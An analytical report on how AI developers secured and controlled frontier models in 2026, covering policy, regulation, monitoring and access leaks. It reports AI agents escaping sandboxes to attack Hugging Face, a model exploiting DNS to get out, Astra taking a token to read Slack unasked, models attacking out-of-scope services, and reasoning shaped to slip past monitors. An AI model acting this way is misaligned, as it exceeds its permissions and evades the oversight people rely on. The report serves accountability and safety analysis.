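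OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public policy on legal compliance, does not claim a RAND level. It refers to general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, under which outside auditors check that a company runs an organised security programme. The public can't tell from such an audit whether the programme would stop a foreign intelligence service.

A high level on RAND's scale might not have kept the April group away from Mythos Preview either, because the scale covers theft of the model's weights. The group reportedly needed only a contractor's access and the model's location, and there is no sign that it took the weights. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, co-wrote the RAND report. His firm's mistake in 2026, an open test network, was also a different problem from weight theft.

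The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own hardware and laptops rather than in a data centre, though this will probably become rarer.

### Which outsiders does OpenAI's policy cover?

OpenAI wrote its framework, dated May 2026, to satisfy both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says it encrypts model weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person's approval. It also counts training data and customer data among its critical assets. The table shows how far the commitments extend to people and firms outside the company.

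| Outsiders | What OpenAI commits to in the framework |
|---|---|
| Individual contractors | Screening, regular training and monitoring for unusual activity |
| Hosting sites | Access controls and inspections; encryption of the weights |
| Testing firms | Nothing on the security of their systems, though OpenAI "may" ask outside evaluators for advice |
| Data suppliers | Nothing on the security of their systems |
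| Trusted partners | No security conditions |

It is unclear whether "contractors" includes people employed by another company. A freelance engineer who works on OpenAI's systems presumably counts, but a tester employed by Irregular may not, even if both use the same unreleased model.

OpenAI says its list of measures is not exhaustive, and its contracts may have stricter terms. For example, trusted partners must follow Daybreak's rules on logins and network addresses, which are not in the framework. But contracts with testing firms and data suppliers are usually private, so outsiders can't see what those firms must do or whether anyone checks that they do it.

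The framework also mainly covers very large harms, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A borrowed login at a supplier could start a much more serious attack, but on its own it might seem too small to matter on that scale.

OpenAI wrote in one of its commitments that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that a model cannot freely send data out of its closed-off space. In July, within months of that commitment, OpenAI's agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. The commitment may have accurately described the default settings, but readers could learn little from it about whether the restrictions would withstand a capable model.

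Other developers' policies are often vague too. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they scored used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that adopted each competitor's best practice would have scored 54%, so companies could already have made much stronger promises.

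Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own leaders also make the final decisions about its safeguards. An internal group recommends safeguards, which the leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outside expert may advise the group but has no vote.

### What do the laws require?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement would apply to a contractor who copied the weights, but it is much less clear that it would apply to one who lent a friend a login, or to a data supplier that lost a developer's grading rules.

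Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that nobody knows exactly what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is less than the price of the API credits OpenAI used to scan Linux for flaws. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

In Europe, a developer can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI says the Code also requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the models it covers. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its framework, so European officials may know more than the public about OpenAI's rules for vendors.

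California's first major legal challenge to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators detailed information about all of these incidents.

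The state has yet to prove these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit seems to single it out for something every major AI lab has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. If the court accepts that charge, developers will have to take more care that what they say publicly matches what they do. The case will probably not settle who is responsible when a supplier runs the test, because OpenAI ran this one itself.

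### What changed after the summer?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then began to rebuild its research systems and described the first changes in its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and checked each kind of job before letting it resume. It put stronger sandboxes around code written by models and began removing shared internal services that a model might attack. It designed its network controls so that a model that broke into one job or service would not automatically gain internet access.

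OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now works in several stages. Detectors first check a model's internal activity at every token. If they find something worrying, automated investigators look at the model's reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

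This is a clear improvement on the rules in June because doubt should now lead to a pause. In June, staff traced an alert to a test and decided they did not need to stop it. The monitoring is expensive, however. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

The changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI described its new network controls, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The escape is a good reason to give more weight to tests of a safeguard than to a description of it.

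On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post about reviews before and during training. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

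Six weeks later, the company announced that every research job involving AI agents must have an approved safety case. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how a system called Control Room enforces this:

1. A researcher's job requests an ID from Control Room before it starts.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, OpenAI's servers check whether that ID still has permission.
3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room cancels the permission, and the model produces no more output within 35 seconds.
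4. If Control Room itself stops working, no research job gets any output.

The design is sensible because the check is on the servers that run the model, so individual research teams cannot forget to include it. But a fast stop helps only after a person or system decides to use it, and most of the delay before the Hugging Face attack came from people who missed or misunderstood warnings. Much also depends on how strictly OpenAI reviews the safety cases, given that it had recently called rigorous safety cases an aspiration.

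OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, brings these measures together and divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, frontier models train without live internet access, behind several layers of sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model internally, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. The move from research to internal deployment is therefore important, because the model loses much of its isolation before it is released to the public.

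These reforms mainly protect OpenAI's own systems. A sandbox in OpenAI's data centre does not close an open connection on a testing firm's machines. OpenAI may be able to monitor and cut off a model that a testing firm uses through OpenAI's servers, but it would still need to require the firm to check its own network. Neither the August post nor the framework requires this check.

### How much can outside evaluators see?

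The 30-minute target and the 35-second limit are OpenAI's own figures. Someone outside the company has to test such measures to find out whether they work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outsiders work on their premises.

Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories. One excluded category is "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, which Anthropic said had a high risk of leaking.

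OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November are considerably narrower.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
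| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

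Most of these terms come from thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. None of the four is assigned to inspect suppliers or testing firms either, so even if all four reported good results, the public would not know whether a contractor could pass on a login.

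Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

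Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors investigate. The article notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. Each exception is reasonable, but together they could cover almost anything awkward for OpenAI. In a statement to NPR, which Boise State Public Radio carried, OpenAI said there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

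Outside evaluators need enough time and people as well as access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

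### Why keep the designs secret?

Developers have good reason to guard their designs. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the ideas behind a model, which are scattered across code, documents and people's heads. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to steal one. The report lists 44 ways to attack such knowledge and proposes five security levels for it, like those for model weights. On this view, every evaluator who learns how a model works could leak those ideas.

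But a model's design can also determine whether anyone can supervise it. Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI's investigators used these steps to work out what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and its new monitors read them too. Some researchers worry that companies will build models that do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but raised concern about a race towards models that people can't monitor.

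An evaluator without access to the design can still test how often a model's written reasoning matches what it does, but would find it much harder to tell whether a planned change will make the next model less readable. Anthropic's exception for architectures makes sense for security, but it withholds information METR may need to judge future risks. Letting two or three named evaluators read the designs on site, without taking copies, would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it.

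### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones in the autumn. The team suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

OpenAI says its investigation found that the researchers it dismissed had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to an outsider. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

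The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's investigators or leaders focused on their contact with Greenblatt and their use of disappearing messages. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on readable reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was on the OpenAI team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything to The Information.

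Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is right, the company left an employee with permissions she did not want, which is the kind of mistake least privilege is supposed to prevent.

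Outsiders can't tell which account is correct, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, since its staff found a recorder in a conference room on 30 September. But all three researchers had been pressing for more cooperation on safety, and their dismissals may discourage others even if OpenAI had good grounds. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns.

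That fear would weaken the new assessments, because employees often know which problems an evaluator should look for. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover employee discussions, disputes and a secure on-site workspace. But Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, so a worried employee still can't approach Apollo in confidence.

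## Can a developer control a model once others can use it?

To stay in control of a model that others use, a developer must be able to keep unapproved people out, notice misuse, withdraw access, and keep the model within its assigned task. A developer can do well at one of these and badly at another. In 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer's access to two models within hours, yet a group without approval reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks before Anthropic said it was investigating.

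### Was a leak bound to happen?

Security officer David Lindner said the leak of Mythos Preview "was bound to happen" because of the number of users. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

The formula for compromised employee accounts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to leaked access. Here *p* is the chance that any one person leaks access in a given year, perhaps by lending a login or losing a key, and *n* is the number of people with access. The table gives the chance of at least one leak in a year.

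| People with access | If *p* is 1 in 1,000 | If *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Both values of *p* are assumptions, since nobody has published a measured rate. Lindner is right if thousands of people have access and one in a thousand leaks it each year. If the rate is ten times lower, a group of 2,000 will probably go a year without a leak. Hardware keys and lists of approved network addresses are worthwhile because they reduce *p*, which lets a developer approve more people at the same risk.

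The formula also assumes that people leak independently, but one careless administrator can expose a whole company's logins at once. For the same average *p*, this makes leaks rarer but larger. When people share accounts, the developer may not know how many people to count in *n*. The formula also leaves out monitoring, which may discourage people from lending a login but mainly helps by ending leaks sooner.

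The timing of the April leak does not fit Lindner's explanation very well. With 2,000 people and a yearly *p* of one in a thousand, the chance of a leak on any given day is only about 0.5%, but the group reportedly got in on the day of the announcement. One reason may be that the risk is higher that day because interest in a new model is greatest then. Another may be that the group reportedly used a contractor's access, while Lindner counted only employees of the partner companies. He probably did not identify the actual route, but including contractors would strengthen his general point.

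Access control was therefore a weak point in 2026, at least for logins. There is no public sign that anyone stole the weights of a restricted model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How quickly do developers notice misuse?

Anthropic apparently learned about the April group from the press. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from May but did not stop the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic did much better against MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that it accused in February of copying Claude's abilities. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic detected the operation while MiniMax was still training the model it wanted to improve. MiniMax had made more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Repetitive requests on that scale, aimed at a few skills, are much easier to spot than requests from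 a handful of people building simple websites.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to customers. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitors check the model's chain of thought and actions for misbehaviour by the model itself.

Astra's chain of thought is less reliable for monitoring than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models to write their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model with this much control over its written reasoning might also be able to leave out what a monitor is looking for.

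OpenAI then told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of its internal systems and hide what it had done. A sensitive monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. However, the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses must decide which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest priority. The test does not show that Astra would hide sabotage without being told to. But the result is worrying because, over the summer, OpenAI had alerts that people did not treat as urgent.

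### What can withdrawing access undo?

Developers have been best at withdrawing access. Anthropic showed in June it could take a model offline the same day. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and barred its researchers from using it. Both companies still held the only authorised copies, so they did not need anyone else's cooperation.

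A full shutdown, though, also cuts off honest customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the loss of Anthropic's models in June gave OpenAI an opportunity to promote itself. In the month before, OpenAI had signed Trusted Access partnerships with six countries, including Japan and France, and with European Union institutions. A developer that expects to lose customers to a rival may hesitate to shut down a model over a suspicion.

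Cancelling one account is much easier, but a banned user may simply come back. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one, the network replaced it. Replacing a banned account should be much harder in a restricted release because each new user has to pass an identity or company check, although a thief could still take over an approved account.

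### Copying a model through its answers

Withdrawing a model can't undo distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic complains about competitors distilling its models without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News gives the figures for each company:

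| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily make, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. It says it linked each campaign to a company through network addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. The people running the accounts mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

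Later figures were higher, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another Hacker News report, says that Alibaba made 151 million exchanges in a single campaign. Some of the companies used stolen credit cards and API keys, and bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, so a company copying the model may not need an account. If an approved customer sells Claude's answers or stores them carelessly, a competitor could train on them even though the developer checked the customer properly.

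In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" suggesting that the company's new defences had reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That would be a large improvement, but 10% of a campaign like Alibaba's is still about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the February figures gave for all three companies combined. Even 1% would be about ten times DeepSeek's total.

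All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI has also reported more attempts to distil its models, according to The Indian Express, though the newspaper gives no numbers.

The known campaigns targeted publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and there is no public evidence that anyone distilled Mythos. Price alone would not prevent it. At Mythos Preview's output price, 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1.6 million, which a large AI company could afford. Vetting is probably the better obstacle, since a hospital or power company that suddenly sent millions of coding problems would be hard to overlook.

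After a ban, the copier still has the answers it saved and any model it trained on them. Anthropic warns that such a model is unlikely to have the original's safeguards. The copy may also be much weaker than the original, because it can learn only from those answers. A ban still denies the copier answers from the next model, but the developer has to act quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware.

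### How much harm can each kind of leak do?

People often use the word "leak" for losses of very different seriousness.

| | Borrowed login | Copied answers | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider gets | Use of the model on the developer's servers | Saved answers, and perhaps a weaker model trained on them | The whole model |
| Safeguards | Those that apply to the account | None on saved answers; the copier decides for its own model | The thief can remove them |
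| What the developer can do | Cancel the login | Refuse further answers | Very little |
| What the outsider keeps | Anything saved before the login stopped working | The answers and any model trained on them | Everything |

A borrowed login is usually the least harmful kind of unauthorized access, but the harm depends on whose account it is. Someone who borrows an ordinary customer's account is still subject to the public safeguards. An account approved for GPT-6 Cyber has far fewer safeguards, and one day of access could be enough to obtain a working exploit.

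Recent tests by the British institute AISI suggest what an outsider could do with an unfiltered model. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI tested the models without the public versions' cyber safeguards, and a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

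A thief with the weights could work under similar conditions if they paid for the hardware. A real attack would still be harder than the test, because a setup error had placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and a real attacker would also have to break into the network and avoid any defenders.

OpenAI now encrypts its saved copies of Astra, so a thief who took only the files could not run them. But the servers that run the model presumably have to decrypt it, so an intruder who controlled those servers might still get a usable copy.

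### Does the model stay within its task?

A developer can approve the right users and still lose control of what the model does, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. After that attack, OpenAI created a test called ExploitGym Honeypot to measure how often a model leaves its assigned scope. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI selects some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems its agents were working on in July.
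2. It hides a second flag in a nearby service that is not part of the task. One such service is an internal store of Python packages, with a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator.
3. The model tries to solve the assigned problem, and OpenAI counts the runs in which it attacks the other service.

Breaking into the planted service takes effort but is easier than solving the assigned problem. A model that keeps failing at its task could therefore get a flag by attacking the service, which it has no permission to do.

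Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber stayed within scope in 94.49% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%.

If runs were independent, at these rates a user would have an even chance of seeing at least one violation after about 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Cyber and about 990 with GPT-6 Cyber. This is a big improvement, but a testing firm may carry out thousands of runs in one job. If all those runs were as hard as these, GPT-6 Cyber would probably still leave its scope at least once.

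Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in every run when OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment. The true violation rate could still be above zero. For example, a model with no violations in 1,000 independent runs could plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.3%.

OpenAI ran the test on its own models, and the results depend heavily on the conditions. In figures published with Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. That is ten times the rate for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a related model of the same generation, so the two sets of results probably come from different settings. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with its predecessor is safer than treating 0.07% as a general rate of misbehaviour.

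Astra itself never attacked the planted service, but it did much worse in a test by AISI. OpenAI reports that AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm anyone. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. With clearer instructions against using the internet, it went out of scope in 2 of 500. These results support OpenAI's warning that the honeypot result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

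The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the Hugging Face attack. This could be a loose description of the honeypot test itself. But if OpenAI did train the model on something similar, the 0.07% figure is weaker evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, which cites The Verge, reports that this still worries OpenAI and that the company tries to make its tests realistic. AISI found it equally hard to rule out that a model behaves worse because it suspects a test. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it may have attacked outside targets only because it thought they were fake. But Mythos 5 also wrote that the internet was simulated while it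 was attacking real systems.

OpenAI tested the models in conditions closer to everyday use by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra's rate of 0.063% is low, but a popular coding tool may handle millions of tasks. OpenAI's employees may also use the model differently than its customers do.

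The developer can add technical barriers in case the model does not stop by itself. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to attack its own isolated environments. The models combined several flaws to escape and run code on the host computers, and OpenAI used what it learned to fix software and tighten its network restrictions.

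OpenAI can't isolate a customer's copy of the agent in the same way, because a company that wants to test its live systems has to connect the model to them. OpenAI recommends that customers use sandboxes, review the model's actions and have people oversee risky work. The customer therefore takes over part of the control of the model.

### Is an imperfect restriction worth having?

Some people think a restriction is pointless once anyone gets around it, because an attacker needs only one way in and a single good exploit may work against software that many people use. Lindner went furthest, concluding from the April leak that China already had Mythos.

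The Next Web made a related criticism when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber. It argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, but not who gets access to it. OpenAI has separate access rules for Daybreak, but a careful assessment of a model's abilities won't help much if those rules fail.

The sceptics' argument is stronger because restricting a model also harms honest users. Willison (2026) supported the restriction of Mythos Preview in April, but wrote in July that the Hugging Face attack was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security. The harm to honest users is certain, while the benefit of restriction depends on how well the developer keeps attackers out.

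But a leaked login gives access to a few people for a limited time, while a general release gives it to everyone. If 2,000 users each have a yearly leak probability *p* of one in a thousand, a developer should expect about two leaks a year. If each leak takes two weeks to notice and stop, outsiders have access for about 28 days a year. Cutting that time to one day reduces the total to about two days. The harm may not fall as sharply, because an attacker can do a lot in a day, but attackers still have much less opportunity than they would after a public release. The sceptics are right about weights, since one theft can end the restriction permanently.

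Restricting access also makes leaks easier to trace. When each account belongs to an identified person or company, the developer can find out who leaked access and remove them. A partner's employees have good reason not to lend a login, because they could lose their jobs or face prosecution. Traceability works less well against people the developer and its government can't reach. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in February and listed both again in September.

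Delay is useful only if defenders fix flaws during the head start, which many open-source maintainers have struggled to do. It also does less harm if the developer quickly approves the defenders who need the model. An imperfect restriction is therefore reasonable when the developer still holds the only copy of the weights and can detect someone using another person's login within a day or two. It is much harder to justify when outsiders can use the model unnoticed for weeks while hospitals and independent researchers wait for approval.
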